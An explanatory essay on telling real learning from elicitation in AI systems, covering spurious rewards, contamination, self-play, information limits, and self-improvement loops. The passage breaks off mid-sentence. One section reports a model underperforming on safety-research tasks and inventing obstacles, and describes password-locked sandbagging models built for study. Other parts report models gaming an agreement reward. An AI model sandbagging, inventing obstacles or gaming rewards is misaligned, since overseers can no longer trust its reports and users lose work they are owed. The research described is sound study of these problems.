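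The gains were also mostly limited to Qwen models. Llama and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved little or got worse with random or wrong rewards. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) later found that such rewards could help Llama, but only on two types of task.

Shao and colleagues attribute much of the effect to the model's habit of writing Python. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its answers and got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training with poor rewards, it wrote Python in about 90% or more of its answers. Problems on which the model switched from ordinary language to code accounted for 58.3% of the average gain.

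The team explains why random rewards would strengthen a useful habit by pointing to clipping, a limit that GRPO sets on how far a round of updates can push a token's probability. A common limit is 20% above the old value. A token with a 1% probability reaches that limit at 1.2%, but a token at 90% never can, because it would have to exceed 100%. With random rewards, upward and downward pushes should cancel out on average. Clipping cuts off some of the upward pushes on rare tokens, so those tokens lose probability and common habits become more likely. When the researchers removed clipping, performance rose in some runs and fell in others.

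Other researchers dispute this. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's outputs are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes another theory, in which accurate models suffer less from random rewards because they produce fewer wrong answers that the rewards could reinforce.

### Had Qwen memorised the test?

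Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed memorization as another explanation. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. It completed 54.6% of the questions word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer test, Qwen completed none of the questions word for word and answered 2% correctly.

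The team then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. Training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen on these problems, but training with random rewards produced no reliable gain. Wu and colleagues concluded that the earlier gains came from contamination, and that training had helped the model recall answers it had memorised.

That probably explains much of Qwen's result on MATH-500, but not all of it. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found a small gain on a clean test, and the gain came on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. The paper interprets this as training bringing out existing abilities, such as laying out a solution in a standard way.

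Mao and colleagues found much larger gains on newly generated problems, using two checkpoints of OLMo. One came from the end of its main training and the other from slightly later, after 5 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text. They trained both on identical answers with identical random rewards, in 16 runs each. With one set of answers, the later checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6. The later checkpoint's best run went from 13.5% to 80.0%. Memorised test answers can't explain its larger gains, because the problems were new, and neither can the quality of the training answers, because both checkpoints had the same ones. The later checkpoint seems to have had more unused ability.

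Anyone who claims that a model improved by learning from some signal should therefore repeat the training with random rewards. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, correct rewards beat random ones by 7.7 points, whichever baseline is used, and only that difference can be credited to the information in the correct answers. The control needs several runs because a single one could mislead, as shown by an average gain of 4.5 points and a best result of 80%. It also needs more than one family of models. Shao and colleagues warn in a revised abstract that large gains on Qwen may not reflect any real improvement in capability.

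However, beating the control doesn't prove that the model learned something new. At one stage of OLMo's training, correct rewards worked well and random ones did not, but Mao and colleagues think the model already had much of the relevant knowledge.

### Scaffolds and longer answers

A scaffold can turn pass@k into an ordinary score. The model that solves each programming problem on 8% of attempts can be placed in a scaffold that runs reliable tests on every program and stops at the first that passes, with a limit of 32 attempts. The system will then solve 93% of problems, using about 12 attempts per problem on average. The jump from 8% to 93% comes from computing power and a good checker, with no change to the model.

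More computation doesn't always help. Zhang and colleagues tested power sampling, which repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer to favour text to which the model assigns high probability. It raised scores on MATH-500 by 2.4 to 3.5 points for three models. But with power sampling, the smaller Qwen model solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once in eight runs, compared with 408 with ordinary sampling. The method made that model more consistent without increasing the number of problems it could solve. On the harder AIME problems, power sampling gave no consistent gain.

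Reinforcement learning can also increase the computation a model uses, even when no one intends it to. On AIME, the trained model's answers averaged 6,504 tokens, twice as long as the original's. Comparing their scores therefore partly means comparing short answers with long ones, even though both models had the same maximum length.

### Models that had been holding back

A model's score may also jump because the model had been performing below its ability and then stopped doing so. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had underperformed in this way. Its researchers gave the model pairs of coding tasks that were technically the same but described as either safety research or capabilities research. According to extracts in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the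 capabilities version. It often invented obstacles instead of openly refusing.

OpenAI then subtracted the weight changes associated with one training dataset from the finished model. The model completed more of the safety tasks and the gap disappeared, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. Anyone who saw only the safety scores before and after might have thought the model had become better at research. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was strategically hiding its abilities, and considered excessive caution the simplest explanation.

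Researchers have studied deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, by building models that do it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. A few good demonstrations often restored the hidden ability, and sometimes also restored abilities locked with other passwords.

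In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) unlocked eleven such models by adjusting their internal activity, recovering 94 to 101% of the missing performance. As they moved the activity towards its value in honest answers, accuracy stayed low until the activity crossed a threshold, then rose. An adjustment fitted on school science questions also restored hidden knowledge of hazardous subjects, which those questions could hardly have taught. These locks were artificial, and it's unclear whether a model that learned to hold back in ordinary training would be as easy to unlock.

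### Telling elicitation from learning

The most informative comparison gives the old and new models the same large number of attempts. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the original model solved 30% of the AIME problems at least once in 16 attempts, while the trained model solved 19.3% on a single attempt. The trained model's higher single-attempt score could therefore, in principle, have come entirely from problems the original could already solve. But the trained model solved 40% in 16 attempts, which suggests that training also made harder problems solvable in a practical number of attempts. The original might still catch up if given hundreds of attempts, and Yue and colleagues' curves show why a tester should check.

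Light fine-tuning of the old model can find ability that repeated sampling misses, such as knowledge the model shows only when the prompt contains a password. To show that the ability was already there, the training examples must contain too little information to teach the task. The answer to a question with four options carries at most two bits, so ten answers carry at most 20 bits. If training on those ten answers raised a model's accuracy from 25% to 80% on thousands of questions about law, medicine and history, the model must have known most of the material already. Long worked solutions from a stronger model are much less suitable, because they might teach the skill being tested.

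*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) makes this kind of test stricter. It trains a random fraction of the model's weights for 100 steps, divides the result by what full fine-tuning achieves, and repeats the procedure on similar models thought to lack the behaviour. If the suspect model needs far fewer trainable weights than the others, it probably had the behaviour already. A failure to bring out the behaviour is less informative. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when nobody can supply good demonstrations, which could happen if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of its testers.

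The best evidence that a model learned a new ability is success on tasks that the old model never solves, even with many attempts, the new model's prompt and tools, and light fine-tuning. If the old model fails all 128 attempts at a problem, its true success rate could still be about 2%. The tasks should also be new, as Manufactoria's were, so that the model could not have seen the solutions before.

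## Does a large gain need an intelligence outside the system?

If a model gains an ability it really lacked before, the knowledge behind that ability must have come from somewhere. Some people argue that it must have come from an intelligence outside the system, since no program can produce more information than people put into it. Two sets of theorems seem to support this view, but programs that mastered board games with little more than the rules seem to disprove it.

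### What processing cannot add

The first theorem is the data-processing inequality. It concerns mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Let *W* be some fact about the world, *X* the data a system has, and *Y* anything the system computes from *X*. Then

I(*Y*; *W*) ≤ I(*X*; *W*)

Processing can lose information about *W* but can never add any. If someone flips a coin in a locked room, a system with no data from the room has zero bits of information about the result, even after a year of computation.

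A self-improvement loop with no outside source is in the same position, because it computes all its new training data from what it already has. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the inequality therefore seems to make synthetic (model-generated) data worthless.

The argument is correct for facts like the coin flip. A closed system can't work out who won an election that took place after its training data ended. But the argument fails for chess and mathematics. The best move in a chess position follows from the rules, so a player with unlimited time could find it without learning anything more about the world. The inequality comes from Claude Shannon's theory of information, which measures uncertainty about random outcomes. A fixed consequence of known rules involves no such uncertainty, so both sides of the inequality are zero. The inequality still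 holds, but it doesn't limit how well a system can learn to play.

### No free lunch

The other theorems are about search. A search method tries candidates and uses their scores to decide what to try next. In 1997 David Wolpert and Bill Macready proved that all methods that never repeat a candidate do equally well on average across every possible way of scoring the candidates. According to the Santa Fe Institute, where Wolpert is a professor, one method can be slightly better than another in most circumstances only if it is far worse in the rest.

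Suppose there are three boxes, each of which may contain a prize, and a player may open two. The player will find at least one prize in exactly six of the eight possible arrangements, whichever boxes they open and even if their second choice depends on what was in the first, so no strategy beats opening boxes at random.

Suppose 1,000 boxes in a row contain amounts of money that rise steadily to a single peak and then fall. A player who knows this can open two neighbouring boxes near the middle, rule out the half on the side of the box with less money, and repeat. This finds the peak after opening about 20 boxes, while opening boxes at random takes about 500 on average. A method can beat blind search only if the problem has structure that the method exploits.

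William Dembski, a mathematician and leading advocate of intelligent design, based an argument about where information comes from on this. He was mainly attacking Darwin's theory, but he applied the argument to computer programs too. It concerns "specified complexity", his term for a result that is highly improbable and matches a pattern someone could describe independently. Evolutionary algorithms seem to produce such results by making random changes to candidates and keeping those that score best.

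Dembski replied that this success depends on the fitness function, the rule that scores the candidates. In *Evolution's Logic of Credulity*, a response to the biologist Allen Orr quoted in The Panda's Thumb's *Intelligent Design explained* (2006), he wrote that evolutionary algorithms "cannot, on average, outperform blind search" over the widest classes of fitness functions. A programmer who gets a good result must therefore have a fitness function that suits the algorithm. Finding that function among all the possible ones is also a search, and Dembski argued that it is no easier than the original one. On this view, the programmer put the information into the fitness function, and the algorithm created none.

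In Metanexus' *America's Obsession with Design*, Dembski applied the argument to a radio antenna that an evolutionary algorithm had designed. He wrote that the fitness function "readily supplies the complex specified information" that the antenna seems to acquire without a source. He considered a checkers program by Kumar Chellapilla and David Fogel more striking. It combined neural networks with an evolutionary algorithm and began with only the rules and a few basics. In 2001, Chellapilla and Fogel reported that it had reached expert level. If Dembski is right, the information in its strategy came from the people who defined winning and decided how to select the networks.

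### What the critics answered

Wolpert was unimpressed by this use of the theorems and called Dembski's treatment "written in jello". According to The Panda's Thumb's *Dembski "Displaces Darwinism" mathematically* (2005), Dembski sent his critics a paper that year with a displacement theorem meant to fill in the details.

The main objection is that averaging over all fitness functions is the wrong comparison. In nearly all of those functions, similar candidates have unrelated scores. But a small change in how a checkers program values its pieces usually changes only a few of its moves, so similar programs tend to get similar scores.

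The biologist Joe Felsenstein argued similarly that in nature, physical interactions weaken with distance, which makes fitness surfaces much smoother than random ones. The Panda's Thumb's *Game over for antievolutionary No Free Lunch argument* (2015) quotes a reply by Winston Ewert on the blog of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design. Ewert agreed that this smoothness would supply some "active information", meaning information that helps a search succeed. This concession is important because it allows ordinary physics to be a source of that information. Whether someone designed the laws of physics is a separate question from whether a search needs an intelligent helper.

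Orr also objected that the theorems don't hold for co-evolution, in which the fitness function changes as the candidates change. *NFL定理をめぐるDembski*, a Japanese wiki page about the controversy, quotes Dembski's reply that co-evolution does not overcome the displacement problem. Wolpert and Macready's later work partly supports Orr. They found that when agents train together to produce a champion, some methods beat others on average over all problems. But this exception doesn't cover the usual kind of biological co-evolution, which has no champion.

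A 2006 Panda's Thumb article gives a weaker reply, that the theorems actually make optimisation look easy. A sample of 300 random candidates does have a 95% chance of including one from the best 1%. But if nearly all random checkers players are hopeless, the best 1% may be hopeless too.

Dembski was right that a search needs a suitable problem, and in a board game people supply the rules that make the problem suitable. But they can write the rules without knowing how to play well. Richard Wein's TalkOrigins critique, *Not a Free Lunch But a Box of Chocolates*, treats the checkers networks as a counterexample to Dembski's position, partly because the program's makers did not need to know its strategy themselves.

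### Three days of Go

In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, produced a much stronger example. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with random moves and learned only from games against itself. It improved by repeating four steps:

1. A neural network looks at a position, gives each possible move a probability, and estimates the chance of winning.
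2. A search program uses the network and the rules to explore 1,600 continuations. The move it settles on is usually much better than the network's first choice.
3. The program plays both sides of a game this way until one side wins.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual winner.

The improved network then guides the next searches, which produce better games to learn from. The network learns from the search rather than from a stronger player. Search still added a lot of strength in the finished program. After a longer run of 40 days, the final network was rated 3,055 on its own and 5,185 with search, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

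In its better-known training run, AlphaGo Zero took 36 hours to surpass AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The run ended after 72 hours, and AlphaGo Zero then beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months and had learned partly from human games.

The two programs also differed in design, so the 100–0 score doesn't show what difference the human games made. The team also trained a network of the same design on expert moves, which is a better comparison. That network was stronger at first and always better at predicting human experts' moves, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours. At least in Go, an outside teacher was not necessary for superhuman play and may have been a handicap.

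People still contributed a great deal to AlphaGo Zero. They designed its search and learning procedure and gave it the rules, a scoring system, a network laid out like the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position does not change its value. When Silver and colleagues trained different networks on the same self-play games, a newer type of network added more than 600 rating points, and combining two networks into one added about 600 more. These gains came from human engineering, although the engineers did not need to know which moves were good.

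AlphaGo Zero improved itself by producing its own training data, and each better network produced better data for the next one. But the learning rule, the search and the network's design stayed the same, so the program never became better at designing Go programs.

### Fast by the clock, slow by the number of games

DeepMind then generalised the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that the new program, AlphaZero, passed the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training. In a later match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that all the independent training runs reached a similar level, so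 luck in training can't explain the result.

AlphaZero's rapid gain in ability took a lot of computation and practice. During its four hours of training, 5,000 specialised processors were generating games, for a total of 20,000 processor-hours, or more than two years on a single processor. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) reports that AlphaZero needed about 20 million games. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play fewer than 200,000, so AlphaZero needed more than a hundred such lifetimes of practice.

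AlphaGo Zero similarly played 4.9 million games in three days, taking about 0.4 seconds to choose each move. If an average game lasted 200 moves, one machine playing one game at a time would have needed about 12 years to play them.

The two reports on AlphaZero show how much training time depends on the set-up. In the 2017 preprint, AlphaZero surpassed AlphaGo Lee at Go after 8 hours and 165,000 training steps. In the 2018 article, it took 30 hours, almost four times as long, but only 74,000 steps, less than half as many.

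The gain was also narrow. Although the learning method was general, DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

### How much of the gain came from the game?

Self-play worked long before AlphaGo Zero, and researchers disagreed about why. In 1992 Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained a network to play backgammon against itself using temporal-difference learning. After each move, this method adjusts the network's previous estimate of its chance of winning towards its new estimate. At the end of the game, it adjusts the last estimate towards the actual result. A later version, TD-Gammon, became one of the best backgammon players in the world. By then Tesauro had added features based on expert knowledge, such as the chance that an opponent would hit an exposed piece, and the program looked several moves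 ahead.

Pollack and Blair (1996) observed in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?* that TD-Gammon's learning method had not led to similar breakthroughs in other games. They suspected that the program's success was largely due to backgammon itself, so they tried to reproduce Tesauro's early result with a much cruder method. *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (Pollack and Blair, 1998) describes the experiment more fully.

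Their network had 3,980 weights, all starting at zero. In each round they made a copy, added small random changes to its weights, and had the two networks play a few games with the same dice rolls. If the copy won clearly enough, they moved the original's weights 5% of the way towards the copy's. They did not use gradient descent or estimate how any particular move had affected the result.

After 100,000 rounds, the network won about 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on the preferences of human experts. The best network reached 45%. Pubeval played no part in the training. When Pollack and Blair repeated the run ten times, only one of the new networks was competitive, because the rules for accepting a change had become strict too early. After they made the strictness depend on how often the copies were winning, all ten succeeded.

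Pollack and Blair proposed that such a simple method worked partly because, until the two sides' pieces have passed each other, the chance of winning in backgammon usually stays between about 15% and 85%. Even a poor player therefore has something to gain or lose from almost every move. They also proposed that the dice helped by forcing the players into a wide variety of positions.

The other reason is that self-play supplies an opponent of the right strength. To test this, the researchers trained new players against fixed opponents from different stages of the first run. Players facing a weak opponent learned quickly, then slowed down once they were winning most games. Those facing a strong opponent learned very slowly at first because they almost never won. Players that trained against their own current champion outperformed all those trained against fixed opponents.

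The structure that Dembski's critics pointed to was visible here as well. As the champion improved, copies of it with small random changes won more of their games against it, although one might expect them to win fewer. Pollack and Blair suggest that this happened because small changes to a good player leave most of its moves the same, but they also list other possible reasons, including the difficulty of telling two strong players apart in a few games.

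*Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* concluded that Tesauro's learning method had helped but was not essential. Tesauro (1998) replied in his *Comments* on the paper that it had underestimated the difference. He tested his 1992 networks against Pubeval in the same way, and the one closest in design to the paper's network won 55.7% of its games. Each percentage point is worth about 35 points in the rating system for human tournaments, so his network was roughly 400 to 550 points better, which is about the difference between an average player and a world-class one.

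Tesauro suspected that the simple method could learn only a weighted sum of what was on the board and missed how the positions of different pieces affect one another. When he repeated the experiment, his best score was 41%, and the weights were still so small that the network could represent little more than such a sum. He presented this as a hypothesis. The method might also have needed far more time, or the network might have had too many weights for random changes to work well.

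Both sides have a good point. The game and the self-play set-up were enough to take a blank network from almost no wins against Pubeval to 40%, and a better learning method added a large further gain. Pollack and Blair's advice to test a successful set-up with "the weakest possible algorithm" is still useful for judging a jump, because if a crude learner makes most of the same gain, the sophisticated one should not get most of the credit.

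It's harder to say how far the backgammon result applies to other games. Pollack and Blair warned that in games without dice, such as chess, a program that plays itself may keep repeating the same kinds of game. DeepMind's engineers dealt with this by adding randomness themselves. AlphaGo Zero chose its first 30 moves of each training game partly at random, and random noise in its search meant it could try any move.

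### How computation can add something

The rules of a game determine what counts as good play, but someone who knows only the rules can't play well. Classical information theory is poorly suited to describing the gap between knowing the rules and playing well. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The game's rules and AlphaZero's training procedure fit in a short program, so by this measure the trained network contains very little information, even though it takes up megabytes. The measure ignores the thousands of processor-hours needed to run that program.

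Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that takes computing time into account. They consider only programs that can run within a time limit *T* and choose the program *P* that minimises

length of *P* + average number of bits needed to specify the data, given *P*

The length of the chosen program, called the data's epiplexity, measures the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn. The second term, the time-bounded entropy, measures what still looks random to that observer.

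With these definitions, computation can create information. For example, a secure random-number generator might turn a secret 256-bit seed into a million bits. In Shannon's theory, the output contains at most 256 bits of information. But an observer who doesn't know the seed and has realistic computing power can't predict the output, so its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits. Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming such generators exist. In this example, the new information is useless noise, and the epiplexity stays close to zero.

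Other computations also create structure that a model can learn. The researchers tested this with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers ran three such rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first.

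- Rule 15 produces a simple repeating pattern. The models learned it quickly, and there was little more to learn.
- Rule 30 produces behaviour that is very hard to predict, and the models made no progress.
- Rule 54 produces complicated but partly predictable patterns. The models kept improving as they trained, and this data had by far the most learnable structure.

All three rules are about equally short and take the same amount of computation to run. So a system that generates its own training data can gain a lot or nothing, depending on what it generates.

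The order of the data also affects how much a model learns. When the researchers trained models on records of chess games, the models with enough computing power learned more structure if the final position came before the moves. This is probably because working out the moves from the final position is harder than the reverse and requires a better grasp of the board.

This resolves much of the puzzle about AlphaZero. Its training added no facts beyond those implied by its rules and procedure, but it turned some of those implications into knowledge that the network could use in a fraction of a second. However, the simpler way of estimating epiplexity from a training curve usually gives values several times higher than the more rigorous way. Finzi and colleagues also stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, not whether that structure will help with a particular task.

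### How much a verifier can reveal

Many tasks have no complete set of rules to explore but do have a verifier, such as a set of tests for a program. A verifier needs no intelligence, and there is a strict limit on how much information it supplies. If an attempt passes with probability *q*, the result of the check carries on average at most

H(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*) bits

| Share of attempts that pass | Maximum information per check |
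|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits |

When 1% of attempts pass, a failure is expected and carries only 0.014 bits, while a pass carries 6.6 bits. The learner can find out little from failures alone except that the task is hard. The table also helps explain why self-play is so effective. An evenly matched opponent keeps the chance of winning near 50%, where each result carries the most information on average.

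Suppose a model makes 160,000 attempts during training and its pass rate stays at 1%. The verifier then supplies at most about 13,000 bits, or 1.6 kilobytes. A teacher's worked solution can carry far more information than a single check. If the solution is 500 tokens long and the learner would have given each token a probability of 50%, it carries 500 bits, about as much as 6,200 checks at a 1% pass rate. Some of those bits only describe the teacher's choice of words, but the difference is still large.

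A small amount of information can still raise a score a great deal. If a model knows 1,024 methods for a type of problem, only one of which works, and it picks among them at random, it will score 0.1%. Identifying the right method takes just 10 bits and raises the score to 100%. This fits the evidence that a short period of reinforcement learning often brings out abilities a model already has.

The limit also doesn't apply to everything a system can learn by computation. The results of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games supplied at most 4.9 million bits, or about 0.6 megabytes. But the network also learned from the probabilities that the search assigned to the possible moves in each position, which are much more detailed than a win or a loss. The program calculated those probabilities from the rules and its own network, without help from a better player.

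### When there is no rule or verifier

Most questions about the world, such as whether a new drug will help patients or whether readers will enjoy a novel, can't be settled by a short set of rules the way a game of Go can. A system can still reason about these questions and get better at using what it already knows, but it needs some other signal to find out where its beliefs are wrong.

A model's own judgement may not be enough to produce a large gain. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a medical question 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If it takes a majority vote over hundreds of attempts, the wrong answer will almost always win, and training on the result will make the model more confident in its mistake. Any improvement loop in which a language model grades its own answers carries this risk.

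A simulator has the same weakness if its rules are inaccurate. A robot that practises on a simulated floor with too much friction may learn to walk well there and still slip on a real floor. More practice in the simulator won't reveal the error, but a fall on the real floor might. The real floor is outside the system and provides information the system lacked, even though the floor isn't intelligent.

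## How much of a self-improving system's gain comes from people, teachers and checkers?

Several outside sources contribute to the gains of most systems described as self-improving, and it is often hard to tell how much each contributes. Researchers first argued about this at length over AM and Eurisko, two programs written by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat.

### AM and Eurisko

AM, the Automated Mathematician, appeared in 1976. Lenat gave it some simple concepts about sets and lists, and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for changing concepts and judging which were interesting. AM then produced what looked like whole numbers, multiplication and prime numbers. It also proposed Goldbach's conjecture, an 18th-century claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

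*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) traced how AM arrived at the concept of numbers. Lenat had supplied a test for whether two lists were equal, and AM loosened it into a test for whether they were the same size. A heuristic called CANONIZE then looked for a way to make any two lists of the same size equal, and did so by replacing every item with the symbol T. A list of three things became T T T. Lenat named these lists "Numbers", and AM's other heuristics built arithmetic on them.

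Haase objected that the lists represented numbers mainly to the person reading the output. CANONIZE also recognised only a few built-in kinds of change to a list and could not work on its own results. AM used CANONIZE only once, for its most impressive step.

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained that the methods of AM, Lenat's discovery program, were obscure despite its impressive performance. Some of the published rules depended on undefined terms such as "structurally similar", and others were mixed with the code that controlled the program. One rule gave priority to any topic the user had recently mentioned. A reader therefore couldn't tell how much of the discovery came from the rules, how much from unexplained code and how much from Lenat's input as the user.

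In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown revised Lenat's original explanation of AM's success. AM modified short programs written in Lisp, a language so close to mathematics that a small change to one useful concept often produces another. They conceded that any system producing enough short Lisp programs would produce some that an observer could read as mathematics. Their explanation therefore credits much of AM's success to a language that people had designed, rather than to AM's heuristics.

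Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, complained that nobody had properly tested any of the explanations. He suspected that AM's basic operations produced so many interesting concepts that the heuristics hardly mattered. Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, had provided some evidence for this by applying a set of operations by brute force and rediscovering addition, multiplication, square roots and logarithms. But Shen already knew what AM had found, which may have influenced the choice of operations.

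Eurisko, AM's successor, was supposed to discover new heuristics as well as new concepts. It became famous through Traveller, a science-fiction war game in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) reports that the program's fleet won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and a new Eurisko fleet won again in 1982. The journalist George Johnson reports that most opponents surrendered after a few minutes.

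The program designed fleets, simulated battles between them and looked for general rules to explain why the winner won. It then used those rules to design the next fleets. It began with 20 large ships, close to what the game's designers had calculated to be the best fleet, and ended with 96 smaller ones, most of them slow and heavily armoured.

Lenat contributed a great deal to Eurisko's win. He supplied the starting fleet and added by hand 146 concepts describing the game's rules and design constraints. After about every 12 hours of running time, he removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded the ones he liked. Eurisko spent 1,300 hours on the game, so he must have done this about 100 times. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, but he also said that neither could have won alone, so it is unclear what the percentages mean.

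Eurisko's wins were real, but most came from loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko gave ships that needed 99 people a crew of 101. The first hit then left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

Eurisko reused some of what it learned. A rule it derived in 1981, that the best design was usually nearly but not quite extreme, helped it design the 1982 fleet. But there was little sign that its improvements led to further improvements. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, it found 11 valuable heuristics, none of them both powerful and specific to mathematics. Its attempts to rewrite its own control code always produced bugs.

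### Learning from an answer key

Modern loops usually replace a person's reviews with an automatic check. An early example is STaR, which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues described in *STaR* (2022). It taught GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, to reason before answering:

1. The model reads a few worked examples written by people, then writes its own reasoning and answer for each training question.
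2. The loop keeps the reasoning that led to the right answer.
3. When the model gets a question wrong, the loop shows it the right answer and asks for reasoning that leads there.
4. Training starts again from the original model, using all the reasoning that the loop has kept. The improved model then repeats the process.

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 36.6% when prompted to reason and 72.5% after STaR. Training GPT-J on the answers alone, without reasoning, gave 60.0%. The answers alone were therefore enough for about two-thirds of the gain, and the model's own reasoning added the remaining 12.5 points. STaR is self-improvement because the model wrote the text it learned from, but people still had to supply thousands of questions with answers.

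An answer key is easier to overlook when it only tells a model when to stop. In 2023 several methods seemed to show that models could correct their own reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues pointed out in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that some of these methods compared each answer with the correct one and asked for a revision only if it was wrong. The model could therefore fix wrong answers but never spoil right ones. Researchers call correct answers used this way oracle labels.

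GPT-3.5's score on CommonsenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with oracle labels, but fell to 38.1% after one round of self-correction without them, because the model abandoned so many right answers. Even the gain with labels is unimpressive, because the questions have five options and a program guessing at random among the remaining ones would reach about 82% after one extra guess and 88% after two. On school mathematics problems, the score rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with labels and fell slightly to 75.1% without them.

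Self-correction without labels helps only if the model fixes more answers than it spoils. Suppose it starts with 76% of its answers right, then fixes a fifth of the wrong ones and spoils 7% of the right ones. It gains 4.8 percentage points and loses 5.3, so it ends up slightly worse.

These findings are now out of date. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes a Gemini model trained to correct itself. On a mathematics test, its score rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second, with no hint about which answers were wrong. Before this training, the model's score had fallen by 11 points between attempts. Today's reasoning models routinely notice and fix mistakes in the middle of a solution. The Gemini model could correct itself without an answer key, but its training used one to reward right answers.

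### Loops that write their own questions

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues tried to train a model without human questions and answers. The model both proposes and solves tasks. As proposer, it writes a short program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to find the output. As solver, it must predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples. The proposer gets no reward if the solver always or never succeeds. Otherwise, harder tasks bring a higher reward.

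This raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2% to 50.4%. The mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, even though the model had practised only on programs. The interpreter, an outside source with no intelligence of its own, supplied all the right answers.

The phrase "zero data" describes only this last stage of training. The model had already learned from trillions of tokens, including a great deal of human-written code. The method also improved larger models more, adding 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. This suggests that much of the gain depended on what the model could already do. Some of the gain in mathematics may have been elicitation of existing skills, since related Qwen models can improve on mathematics tests even when trained with random rewards.

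R-Zero, published three months later, removed the interpreter too. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions that another copy, the Solver, should get right about half the time. The Solver answers each question several times, and the most common answer becomes the label. With this method, Qwen3-4B-Base gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests and 7.5 on tests of general reasoning.

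The gains were real, but as the Challenger's questions became harder, the share of correct labels fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. A loop with a Python interpreter doesn't have this problem, because the interpreter is just as reliable on hard programs as on easy ones.

### Why agreement works and then fails

Researchers had trained models on the models' own majority-vote answers long before R-Zero. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022), Huang, Gu and colleagues raised the single-answer score of Google's PaLM on school mathematics from 56.5% to 73.5%. Before training, a majority vote over many of PaLM's answers had already scored 74.4%, so most of the gain came from teaching the model to give the answer it would have reached by voting in a single attempt. Training also raised the majority-vote score to 82.1%, so it did somewhat more than that.

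In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues rewarded models for agreeing with their own majority answer. At first, the models improved about as fast as models trained with correct answers. With longer training, their performance suddenly collapsed because they had learned to give the same answer, such as "1", to every question, which earned the reward by making their answers agree perfectly.

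Stopping early avoids the collapse, but knowing when to stop normally requires a test with correct answers, so the system still depends on an outside source for monitoring.

Self-training works at all because checking can be easier than producing. Most people would struggle to find two numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone can check that 89 and 97 do. If a model judges answers better than it writes them, it can learn from the answers it accepts. Suppose a checker accepts a share *a* of right answers and a share *b* of wrong ones. Among the accepted answers,

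odds of being right = original odds × *a* / *b*

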